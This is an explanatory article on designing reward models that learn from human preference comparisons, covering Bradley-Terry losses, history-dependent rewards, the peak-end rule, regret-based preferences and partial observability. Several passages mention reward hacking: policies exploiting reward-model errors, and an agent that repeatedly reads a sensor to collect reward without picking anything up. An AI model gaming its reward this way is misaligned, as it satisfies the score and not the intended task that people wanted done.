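# Neural network architectures for reward models learned from human preferences when the reward depends on history

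## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviour, trained so that its scores agree with human judgments. Engineers then use the scores to train another system, such as a simulated robot, a game-playing program, or the language model behind a chatbot. This approach is useful because many goals are hard to write as a formula. Nobody has an equation for a properly cleared table or a helpful answer, but most people can look at two attempts and say which they prefer.

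The surrounding vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts) improves by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the environment has a state $s_t$, say the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and the agent chooses an action $a_t$ by a rule called its policy. The environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return,

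$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Often the agent gets only an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, which may leave out part of the state.

People usually write the reward function $r$ by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a network fitted to comparisons. The labellers were contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They watched pairs of segments, each a sequence of observations and actions lasting one to two seconds. They could pick one segment, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and they took three to five seconds per pair on average. Each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of labelling. The same experiments also used scripted labels, where a program that knows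 the true reward picks the segment that earned more of it. Scripted labels take almost no human effort and have a known right answer, but they cover only the kinds of preference that somebody thought to program.

### Fitting the reward, then training the agent

First, a reward model learns from the comparisons. Then an agent learns using the model's output as its reward, since the environment supplies none. Christiano and colleagues ran the two stages concurrently. The agent produced new behaviour, labellers compared pieces of it, the reward model trained on the new comparisons, and the agent continued learning with the updated reward.

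In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and the reward model is finished before policy training begins. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit the reward model on human comparisons and keep the version with the lowest error on held-out pairs. They use that version to label every recorded transition with a reward, then train a policy on the labelled data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the same procedure, with any off-the-shelf offline algorithm for policy training.

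People judge whole segments, but the usual algorithms for training an agent need a reward at every step. The network therefore has to learn per-step rewards from segment-level labels, which shapes much of the design.

This mismatch mostly doesn't arise with language models. In the usual setup, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action, so one score per response is enough. The second stage trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a policy that does so can exploit errors in the reward model. One-stage methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, train the language model directly on the comparisons, so there is no separate reward network to design.

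### From scores to probabilities

To learn from comparisons, a network needs a rule that connects its scores to what a labeller will say. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of the per-step rewards over segment $A$, and $R(B)$ the same for segment $B$. The probability that a labeller prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}},$$

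which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose the network gives $A$ a score of 3 and $B$ a score of 2. The difference is 1, and the predicted probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

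$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A)\,\big].$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose $A$, 0 if the labeller chose $B$, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose $A$, 1.31 if the labeller chose $B$, and 0.81 for a tie. The loss for a tie would fall to 0.69 if the network scored the two segments equally.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 103 and 102 would give the same loss as 3 and 2. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can never determine the absolute level of a reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent saw them. This rescaling can affect the agent's behavior. When segments have equal length, adding a constant to every step changes no comparison, but if episodes can end early, the same constant changes the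 agent's incentive to continue.

If the labeller prefers $A$ in the example, the gradient of the loss pushes the reward for every step of $A$ up and the reward for every step of $B$ down, all with the same strength, $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$. The label doesn't indicate which steps led to the preference. The network can learn this only from many comparisons, as similar steps appear in both preferred and rejected segments.

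Bradley-Terry is an assumption about how people choose, and researchers adjust it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better segment is obvious. This lowers the 0.73 prediction to 0.71 and keeps any prediction from passing 0.95. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, multiplying each step's reward by an importance weight that the model computes from the whole segment. The standard rule is the special case in which every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes another alternative, which scores a segment by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. This score may predict human choices better than the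 reward collected does. The plain sum remains the common starting point, and *PrefO2O* (2026) still uses it.

### Encoder, aggregation and head

None of this says what the network looks like inside. Any network that can produce the scores will fit the loss, and it is convenient to divide such a network into three parts. The encoder $E$ turns the raw input at one step into a vector of features. The aggregation over time, $M$, combines the features of the current step with those of earlier ones. The head $H$, usually small, turns the result into a reward:

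$$x_t = E(s_t, a_t), \qquad c_t = M(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad r_t = H(c_t).$$

Architectures differ in how they build these three parts. In a per-step network the aggregation does nothing, so $c_t$ is $x_t$, and the model combines steps only by adding up their rewards. Yuan and colleagues call this the most common design in preference-based reinforcement learning. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses a feature extractor, a recurrent network and a head network, one for each part.

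A reward model for text has the same parts in very different proportions. The usual design, described in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), feeds the prompt and response through a pretrained language model and multiplies the top-layer vector by one learned set of weights to get the score. The vector has 768 components for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Liu and colleagues observe that when the language model is frozen, fitting the head amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. In practice, developers usually train the whole network together. Encoding and aggregation also overlap in such a model because every layer mixes information across positions, so a single block can perform both functions.

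### Rewards with a memory

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, and non-Markovian if it also depends on earlier ones, as human judgments of a video clip often do. A per-step network can represent only Markovian rewards, so shuffling the state-action pairs in a segment does not change its total score.

Early and colleagues write the general case with a hidden state $h$, a running summary that changes at every step:

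$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).$$

The function $\delta$ updates the summary, $R$ takes it as input, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The return is still the sum of the $r_t$. The summary can be small. In one of their test tasks, an agent moves around a plane, and its state is its position. A treasure zone gives reward only if the agent has already collected a key from another zone. Here $h$ can be a single bit that starts at 0 and changes to 1 in the key zone. Without that bit, the network's input at any position in the treasure zone is the same whether or not the agent holds the key. A designer who knew about the key could add the bit to the state by hand. But usually nobody has listed what the labeller keeps track of, so the network has to learn both $\delta$ and $R$ from the labels.

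Christiano and colleagues considered history-dependent rewards early on. In their Atari experiments, they gave the reward model the four preceding observations, and they suggested in a footnote that a recurrent network could handle environments where the reward depends on the whole sequence.

A reward can depend on history even when the environment's dynamics do not. In the key task, movement is Markovian because the agent's next position depends only on its current position and action, whether or not it has the key. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) handles this situation by tracking the relevant history with a small automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. The environment's state and the automaton's state together define an ordinary Markovian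 problem that standard algorithms can solve. The paper's own algorithm learns faster by treating the two separately, because what it learns about movement before the agent has the key still holds afterwards. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) places the missing state inside the labeller, whose mood or confidence may shift while reading a text, although the text itself still grows one token at a time in a Markovian way.

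*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) takes up the harder case, in which the next observation and the reward both depend on everything so far. In its example, a chatbot's user answers "yes", and the chatbot needs the preceding exchange to understand the word, choose its next reply and judge how satisfied the user is. An agent in such an environment would need a memory even if the reward were Markovian, whereas in the key task it needs one only because of the reward.

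### Four kinds of network

Four standard designs supply most of the parts. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) defines them all in more detail.

A **multilayer perceptron** is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a simple nonlinear function to each component of the result. It is the usual per-step network, taking one state and action at a time.

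A **convolutional network** slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position, so a pattern learned in one corner can be detected anywhere. Pooling steps between the filter layers shrink the image until only a vector of features remains.

A **recurrent network** reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a memory vector, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, using the same function $g$ at every step. This is nearly the hidden-state form of the reward, written as a network. Simple recurrent networks train badly on long sequences because the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through many steps. The common remedy is the LSTM, which adds gates. These are learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep, how much new information to add, and how much of the result to pass on.

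In a **transformer**, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. This operation is called attention, and the weights depend on how well a vector at one position matches vectors at the others. The network processes all positions at once rather than in turn, but it has less built-in structure and so tends to need more training data. With causal attention, a position can use only itself and earlier positions, so the reward at step $t$ does not depend on later steps.

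### What the designer has to decide

The designer first has to find out whether the labellers' preferences depend on the order and history of events, and whether the observation leaves out facts that the reward needs. If the current input contains everything needed for the judgment, a per-step network is enough, with convolutional blocks if the input is an image. Otherwise, the reward model has to combine information from past steps, using a recurrent network or a transformer. A pretrained encoder is also an option for text, images and video. The designer then has to consider the agent, which must act on a reward that may depend on things its own input does not show. Before any long training run, the designer needs to compare the candidate reward models on held-out judgments and on the behaviour they produce, then weigh those results against the labels and computing time available.

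## Deciding whether preferences depend on the order and history of events

Suppose a household robot has to wipe a table (state A) and then set out the plates (state B). One segment contains A and then B, another contains B and then A, and people always prefer the first. A reward model that scores single states gives both segments the same total, $r(A) + r(B)$, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% whatever values the network assigns. The loss on every such pair is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, and a larger network or more labels will not lower it.

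One bit of memory, recording whether A has happened, solves the problem. If B earns 3 once A has happened and 0 otherwise, and A always earns 0, the first segment scores 3 and the second scores 0. The predicted probability rises to 0.95, and the loss falls to 0.05.

In a real dataset, the other pairs would hide most of this. If one pair in five is an order swap and a per-step network gets everything else right with full confidence, its average loss levels off at 0.139 and its accuracy at 90%. These results are good enough that a designer could easily blame the remaining errors on careless labellers.

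The example assumes that the sum has no discount factor and that the two segments contain the same actions as well as the same states. With discounting, the two scores differ by $(1-\gamma)(r(A) - r(B))$, so the network could fit the preference, but only by rating wiping above plates in every context. If the actions differ, as when a robot walks from one spot to another in one segment and walks back in the other, a per-step network that receives the action as input can score the segments differently.

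### What a per-step reward cannot express

The idea of adding memory to the state is older than neural reward models. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied decision problems in which the reward depends on the whole preceding trajectory (the full run of states and actions, of which a segment is a piece). Early and colleagues explain that enlarging the state makes such a problem Markovian again, as the extra bit does in the key task. For the robot, the added memory is a flag that records whether the table has been wiped. But the state space can grow quickly, because ten yes-or-no flags can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

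Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state includes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, held the state fixed and asked which tasks a Markovian reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and for each definition they found tasks that no Markovian reward can express. One such task is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. The agent may choose any of the four directions, but whether a step to the left is correct depends on its earlier steps.

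Their proof uses a smaller case. An agent passes through state $s_0$ and then $s_1$, and in each it chooses action 1 or action 2. The good trajectories use each action once, and the bad ones repeat an action. Write $G_{12}$ for the return from action 1 followed by action 2:

$$G_{12} = r(s_0,1) + \gamma r(s_1,2), \qquad G_{21} = r(s_0,2) + \gamma r(s_1,1),$$

$$G_{11} = r(s_0,1) + \gamma r(s_1,1), \qquad G_{22} = r(s_0,2) + \gamma r(s_1,2).$$

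The two good returns contain the same four terms as the two bad ones, so $G_{12} + G_{21} = G_{11} + G_{22}$. No choice of rewards or discount factor can make both good trajectories score higher than both bad ones, because the left side would then be larger. For a reward model trained on all four comparisons of good against bad, the score differences come in pairs of opposite sign, $x$ and $-x$, $y$ and $-y$. The average loss is lowest when all of them are zero, which gives 0.693 again. A timer would not help, because $s_0$ always comes first, and the model has to remember the first action.

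Abel and colleagues estimated how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and testing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, random sets of policies are not human goals, and the main criterion was strict because it required every acceptable policy to be exactly as good as the others. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest. Abel and colleagues also prove that a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a given task is expressible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that these counterexamples rule out only rewards that are Markovian in the same state space, so enlarging the state is still a possible remedy.

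*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers tasks closer to what people ask for, including tasks with several objectives and tasks involving risk. A single Markovian reward can combine several rewards only as a fixed weighted sum, so, apart from degenerate cases, it cannot express "raise the worst of the scores" or "meet the safety threshold, then go as fast as possible". When risk is involved, many people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that flattens as the total grows. The paper proves that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a Markovian reward that ranks all conceivable trajectories in the same order as the original can only rescale and shift the original return, so it cannot produce this flattening. The intuition is that whether a gamble is worth taking can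 depend on how much the agent has already collected.

The last family, called modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do. For example, the instruction "You should always be able to return to the start state" does not require the agent to go back. For any one environment, some Markovian reward expresses this instruction, but in general no single reward does so in all environments.

A reward model with memory removes only some of these limits. It can represent attitudes to risk by keeping a running total $G_t$ and giving a reward of $f(G_t) - f(G_{t-1})$ at each step. With $f(0)=0$ and no discounting, these rewards add up to $f$ of the final total, whatever the shape of $f$. The same method works for "the worst of several scores" within a single segment, which is all a labeller sees, but it fails when the rule applies to a policy's average scores. If one policy earns 1 on speed and 0 on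 safety, and another earns the reverse, choosing between them by a coin toss averages 0.5 on each, so the worst average rises from 0 to 0.5. But any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, gives the coin toss the average of the two policies' scores, so it cannot score the coin toss above both. Modal tasks require knowledge of the environment, which a record of past states may not contain.

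Even with memory, a reward model cannot express some preferences exactly. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a result about rational choice under uncertainty, to preferences over histories. If the preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, a reward on histories expresses them exactly. Some goals violate the axioms but still have an optimal policy. The paper's example is a goal that sharply distinguishes no chance of an unacceptable event from any chance at all. A reward model of any architecture can only approximate such a goal.

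Using a per-step reward anyway has a cost, and Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, give a way to measure it. They begin with a ranking of trajectories, which may leave some pairs incomparable. A utility then assigns each trajectory a number, or several numbers if there are incomparable pairs. Finally, a Markovian reward has to reproduce the utility as a sum over steps. For a complete ranking, the method chooses the utility $u$ and the reward $r$ together to minimise the squared error

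$$\eta = \lVert u - Br \rVert^2,$$

where each row of $B$ marks the states and actions in one trajectory and when they occur. The utility must respect the ranking and run from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best. The minimum is zero exactly when a Markovian reward suffices. Otherwise, a policy that is optimal for the approximate reward loses at most $2\sqrt{\eta}$ in utility.

Rewards in this scheme may vary with the time step, so a reward of 1 for A at the first step and 0 otherwise fits the wiping example with zero error. The two-action example does worse. If a labeller ranks its four trajectories with no ties and puts the good ones above the bad, the smallest possible $\eta$ is just over 0.25. The bound is then just over 1, which guarantees nothing because it spans the whole range of the utility. The matrix also needs a row for every trajectory, which limits the calculation to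 small problems.

### Peaks and endings

Whether labellers' preferences depend on the order and history of events is an empirical question. The best-known evidence is the peak-end rule, the finding that people remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, and that its length matters little. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman tested the rule on 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients reported their pain every minute during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. Their judgments correlated with the peak pain and the pain in the last three minutes. The procedures varied greatly in length, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad.

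Applied to robot behaviour, the peak-end rule would distinguish some segments that a plain sum scores equally. Suppose a person's moment-by-moment ratings are 1, 5, 3 for one segment and 1, 3, 5 for another. Both add up to 9, but the average of the highest and final ratings is 4 for the first and 5 for the second. A model can reproduce this difference only if it keeps track of the highest rating so far and can identify the last step.

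Kim and colleagues cite Kahneman's work as a reason to give time steps different importance weights. But that work concerned memories of experiences such as an hour of pain, while their labellers watched three-second clips of simulated robots and had little time to forget anything. The peak-end rule seems more likely to matter when labellers watch whole episodes or read long conversations.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) applies the idea to live supervision of a robot. The study analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who watched the robot and intervened when they disliked its behaviour. One hypothesis was that the perceived value of the behaviour falls steadily until the person intervenes. The other, motivated by the peak-end rule, was that it rises to a peak and then drops. The method turns each hypothesis into comparisons between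 moments before the intervention. Value functions trained on these comparisons were good at forecasting corrections, while comparisons between the planned and the corrected motion were better for inferring the person's goal. The course of events before a correction is therefore informative, but this is not yet evidence for memory. The value function scores each state separately, so its output can rise and fall simply because the robot did well and then badly.

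The learning algorithm can also introduce a bias of this kind. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) describes a failure in deep reinforcement learning where value estimates overweight extreme moments, and presents it as a computational parallel to the peak-end rule. Adaptive optimisers, which rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, prevent this failure. If a system overrates peaks, the bias may therefore not come from its labellers.

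### Judging the decisions rather than the rewards

People may care about how a segment ends for a reason unrelated to memory: the ending affects what can happen next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare segments by regret, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return an optimal agent would collect from state $s$. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

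$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big].$$

The probability of preferring one segment is then the logistic function of the other segment's regret minus its own.

Suppose two agents start ten steps from a goal in a task that gives a reward of $-1$ per step until the goal is reached, so $V^*(s_0) = -10$. One takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away. Each collects $-2$, so the summed-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first agent ends eight steps from the goal, with a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. The second ends twelve steps away, with a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$. The regret model gives the first a 98% chance of being preferred, which is surely closer to what people would say.

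In another example from the paper, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another avoids the same crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher summed reward even though it will crash, because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far.

A per-step network can represent these preferences, even though they appear to depend on the course of events. The regret of a segment is a sum of terms $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, where $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected return from taking action $a_t$ and acting optimally afterwards. Each term depends only on the current state and action, so regret can explain why people like a segment that ends close to the goal without any memory in the model. It cannot explain a preference between two segments that contain the same state-action pairs in a different order.

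Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. The policies they trained with the regret model also tended to be better. They note that the model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely when labellers lack expertise. It also assumes that people prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes, so buying a lottery ticket counts against an agent even if the ticket wins.

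If people do judge by regret, a network fitted in the usual way, with the plain sum, learns the negative regret of each step, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The network can predict labels well even though engineers mistake its output for a reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the account to text, arguing that people judge the intermediate steps of an argument by where they could lead, even if those steps have earned no reward yet.

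The choice of segments can show whether a preference comes from the order of events or from the prospects at the end of the segment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories that begin and end in the same state, because summed reward and regret then predict the same preferences in a deterministic environment. If people still care about the order of events in such pairs, the prospects from the final state cannot be the reason.

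### When people and scripts disagree

Scripted labels usually come from a per-step reward, but people may disagree with them for reasons other than history dependence. Kim and colleagues measured this disagreement on their navigation, locomotion and manipulation tasks and called it "quite high" on all of them. Their examples need to be examined to see whether history dependence explains it.

In one pair, a four-legged simulated robot (the "ant") lies on its back near the goal in one segment and is upright but farther away in the other. The script ranked the flipped ant higher because it was closer, while the human preferred the upright one. In another pair, the script favoured a walking robot that was falling over. The paper attributes these disagreements to a task reward that leaves out relevant information. But the ant's posture is visible in a single frame, so a per-step network could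 learn to penalise being upside down without any memory of earlier steps.

The labelling instructions also produced some of the disagreement. Labellers were instructed to mark down an ant that had fallen, hovered or headed the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. The labellers were the paper's authors, who knew the tasks well. The measured disagreement therefore reflects a difference between two written rules as well as any difference between people and programs.

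One experiment in the same paper comes closer to real history dependence. The researchers trained a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump, so the reward had to reflect how many rotations the robot had completed. The agent learned the double flip from a reward model with memory but not from a per-step one.

Other work finds the same gap between human and simulated judgments. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar environment returns, while simulated raters did not. The paper also cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on people other than the authors. Much of what researchers know about encoders therefore comes from simulated labels, and whoever wrote the labeling script decided in advance how those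 labels depend on history.

### Whether to copy a labeller's bias

Even if labels depend on history partly because labellers forget, there is a case for reproducing that dependence in the reward model. Early and colleagues point out that effects of earlier events may be cognitive biases but may equally be rational preferences that the state fails to capture. For example, someone may reasonably want the table wiped before the plates arrive. A model that cannot represent a history effect will also attribute it to the states that happen to accompany it, distorting rewards that would otherwise be correct.

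The argument for correcting the bias is that an agent trained to satisfy the peak-end rule is rewarded for arranging one impressive moment and a pleasant finish, but gains little from shortening a long bad stretch in the middle. The colonoscopy patients did experience the minutes that had little effect on their later judgments. If the purpose is to serve people's interests, and the labels are only evidence of those interests, the model should correct for errors of memory.

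Knox and colleagues also raise the possibility of changing how people label. They ask which rule one would want people to follow, and suspect that training or interface design can influence whether people judge outcomes or decisions.

A designer can also model the bias while fitting and drop it afterwards. Kim and colleagues in effect do this with their importance weights, which help predict which segment a person will choose, but the agent receives only the unweighted reward for each step. Whether this removes an error or discards a real priority depends on why the labellers gave some moments more weight, which can't be determined from the comparisons alone. A second round of labelling can help show which preferences persist. People could replay both segments, or rate the behaviour as it happens, as the hospital patients did. It seems reasonable to keep the preferences that persist and correct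 the rest.

### Testing for history dependence

The most direct test is to fit a per-step network and a history model to the same labels and compare them on held-out pairs. The two models should otherwise be as similar as possible. Early and colleagues built their per-step baseline this way, keeping the feature extractor and head of their recurrent models and removing the memory, to measure how much worse a model does when it ignores history. Pairs cut from the same trajectory should all go into the same set, either training or held-out, since otherwise a large model can improve its held-out score by recognising the trajectory.

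Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many held-out pairs. Suppose that, out of 400 such pairs, only the history model is right on 40 and only the per-step network is right on 20. The history model then leads by five percentage points. If the two were equally good, the expected split would be 30 to 30. The observed split is about 2.6 standard deviations from that, so the lead is probably real. With 100 pairs and a split of 10 to 5, the lead is still five points, but the split is only 1.3 standard deviations from even. Kim and colleagues collected between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task, and holding out a fifth of those leaves 20 to 200. Cross-validation, in which every pair is held out once, makes better use of so few labels.

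A random sample may contain hardly any pairs in which order matters, so it helps to build some deliberately by finding segments with nearly the same contents in a different order and asking several people to compare the two segments in each pair. If their answers split evenly, there is no order preference to learn. If they agree and the per-step network stays near 50%, the network is missing a preference about order, as in the wiping example.

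A history model can outperform a per-step model even when people's judgments don't depend on history. It may be using past frames to infer something missing from the current one, such as speed, or it may just be easier to train. In Kim and colleagues' maze tasks, the history model led to better agents even with scripted labels that came from a per-step reward. Two more training runs help narrow down the cause. One trains the history model on segments with their steps shuffled, which destroys the sequence but keeps the contents. The other gives the per-step network an extra handmade input, such as a timer or a flag for a completed subtask.

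| Result on held-out pairs | Probable explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The two models tie, and labellers agree on the order-swap pairs | The history model has seen too few such pairs | Collect more of them and refit |
| The history model leads, and a hand-made input closes the gap | The judgment depends on one known fact about the past | Keep the per-step network and add the input |
| The history model leads, but not with shuffled steps | Order matters, or motion between frames does | Add speed to the input, then test again |
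| The history model leads even with shuffled steps | People respond to a peak or a count, or the history model is easier to train | Try a running maximum or a counter as an input |

The choice of hand-made input matters even when it closes the gap. A timer is the right input for one of Early and colleagues' test tasks, in which a treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step afterwards. In the wiping example a timer also works, but for the wrong reason, because the network can fit the preference by giving more reward for plates, and less for wiping, the later they occur. It then favours a robot that waits a long time between the two jobs over one that goes straight from one to the other. A flag for "table wiped" avoids this problem. To distinguish the timer from the flag, the held-out set should include segments in which the same events happen in the same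 order but at different times.

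## When the reward depends on facts the observation does not show

Even if labellers don't care about the order of events, a reward model may need memory because its current input omits a fact that affects the reward. For example, a robot may have to fetch a full container when full and empty containers look the same from outside. The designer's options depend on whether this information is missing for the labellers, the reward model or both.

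The reward model may receive less information than the labeller. For example, the labeller watches a video in which someone fills a container, while the network receives only the current reading of an unreliable sensor. The labels then carry information about the container's contents, and earlier readings may help the network infer those contents.

The labeller may also not see everything that happened. If the lid stays closed throughout the clip, the labeller has to guess what is inside, and the labels reflect that guess.

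Finally, the missing fact may be about the labeller. Two people who watch the same clip of a slow robot can judge it differently because one is more patient than the other.

### Updating a belief

The standard model of a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for how the hidden state changes and a rule $\Phi(o \mid s)$ for what the sensors show in each state. An observer who knows both rules can keep a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability of each hidden state given everything so far, and update it after every action and observation:

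$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\Phi(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{\bar s} \Phi(o_{t+1} \mid \bar s) \sum_s P(\bar s \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator predicts the next state from the old belief. The factor $\Phi$ then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the container is full or empty with equal probability, its contents never change, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. A first reading of "full" raises the belief in full from 0.5 to 0.8. A second raises it to

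$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.94.$$

If the first reading is "empty", the belief falls to 0.2, and a second reading of "full" brings it back to 0.5.

Suppose the robot now picks up the container after the second reading and receives a reward of +1 if it is full and −1 if it is empty. The expected reward is $\sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$, which is 0.88 after "full, full" and 0 after "empty, full". The last reading is "full" in both cases, so a per-step network predicts the same reward for both and must be wrong on at least one. The single value with the smallest squared error is 0.6, because 80% of containers whose last reading is "full" are full.

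The comparisons may not reveal this error. If a per-step network gives 0.44 for every "full" reading and −0.44 for every "empty" one, its totals are correct for all four pairs of readings. Its loss on two-reading segments can therefore match that of a network with memory. But an agent trained on this reward would receive an average of 0.26 each time it read the sensor on a full container, and could keep reading forever without picking anything up. Segments of different lengths would expose the problem. After three "full" readings, the expected reward should be 0.97, but the per-step total is 1.32.

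### How errors in the belief reach the reward

The exact rules for the hidden state are usually unknown, so the learner has to estimate them from recordings. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse how much relying on estimated rules harms the reward model. They assume finitely many hidden states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu$. The learner fits a POMDP, computes a belief at every step of each recorded segment, and averages the features over the hidden states according to that belief. It then sums these averages over each segment and fits the weights $\mu$ to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model.

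An error in the POMDP affects each of these stages. If the sensor's accuracy is 75% in the learned model, "full, full" gives a belief of 0.90 instead of 0.94. With the true reward of ±1, the expected reward would then be 0.80 instead of 0.88. Because the labels reflect 0.88, fitting the reward to them stretches it to about ±1.1.

Wrong assumptions about how the state changes can cause longer-lasting errors. If the model assumes that the contents never change, and someone empties the container after ten "full" readings, it needs ten "empty" readings to bring its belief that the container is full back to 0.5.

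To keep such errors from building up, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the hidden state forgets its past quickly enough. They measure this with two overlap coefficients between 0 and 1. For $\kappa_P$, take two hidden states and the same action, and ask how much the distributions over the next state overlap. The coefficient is the smallest overlap over all such pairs. $\kappa_\Phi$ is the corresponding number for the observations that different states produce. The condition is

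$$\alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

A more informative sensor makes the condition harder to satisfy, because a sharp reading can magnify a small difference between two beliefs. If $\kappa_P$ is at least 3/4, the condition holds for any sensor with some overlap.

Under this condition, the expected belief error at step $t$ is at most

$$c\,\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha},$$

where $c$ grows in proportion to the error in the learned POMDP. The bound levels off instead of growing with the length of the segment. In the paper's four-state example $\alpha$ is 0.88, so the limit is about eight times $c$.

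The container example is far from meeting the condition. Its contents never change, so $\kappa_P = 0$, and the two distributions of readings overlap by 0.4, which gives $\alpha = 2.8$. With the same sensor, the container would meet the condition only if it switched between full and empty with a probability of at least 0.32 at every step. Yet the 75% estimate causes little lasting error, because further "full" readings push both the correct and the incorrect belief towards 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper acknowledges that it can be too strict when the state mixes slowly or changes almost deterministically. This strictness is a serious restriction for reward models, because many facts that matter to people, such as whether the table has been wiped, rarely change.

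The final result bounds the error in the reward weights. In simplified form,

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho\sqrt{N}} + \frac{TB\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} + R\sqrt{\zeta}.$$

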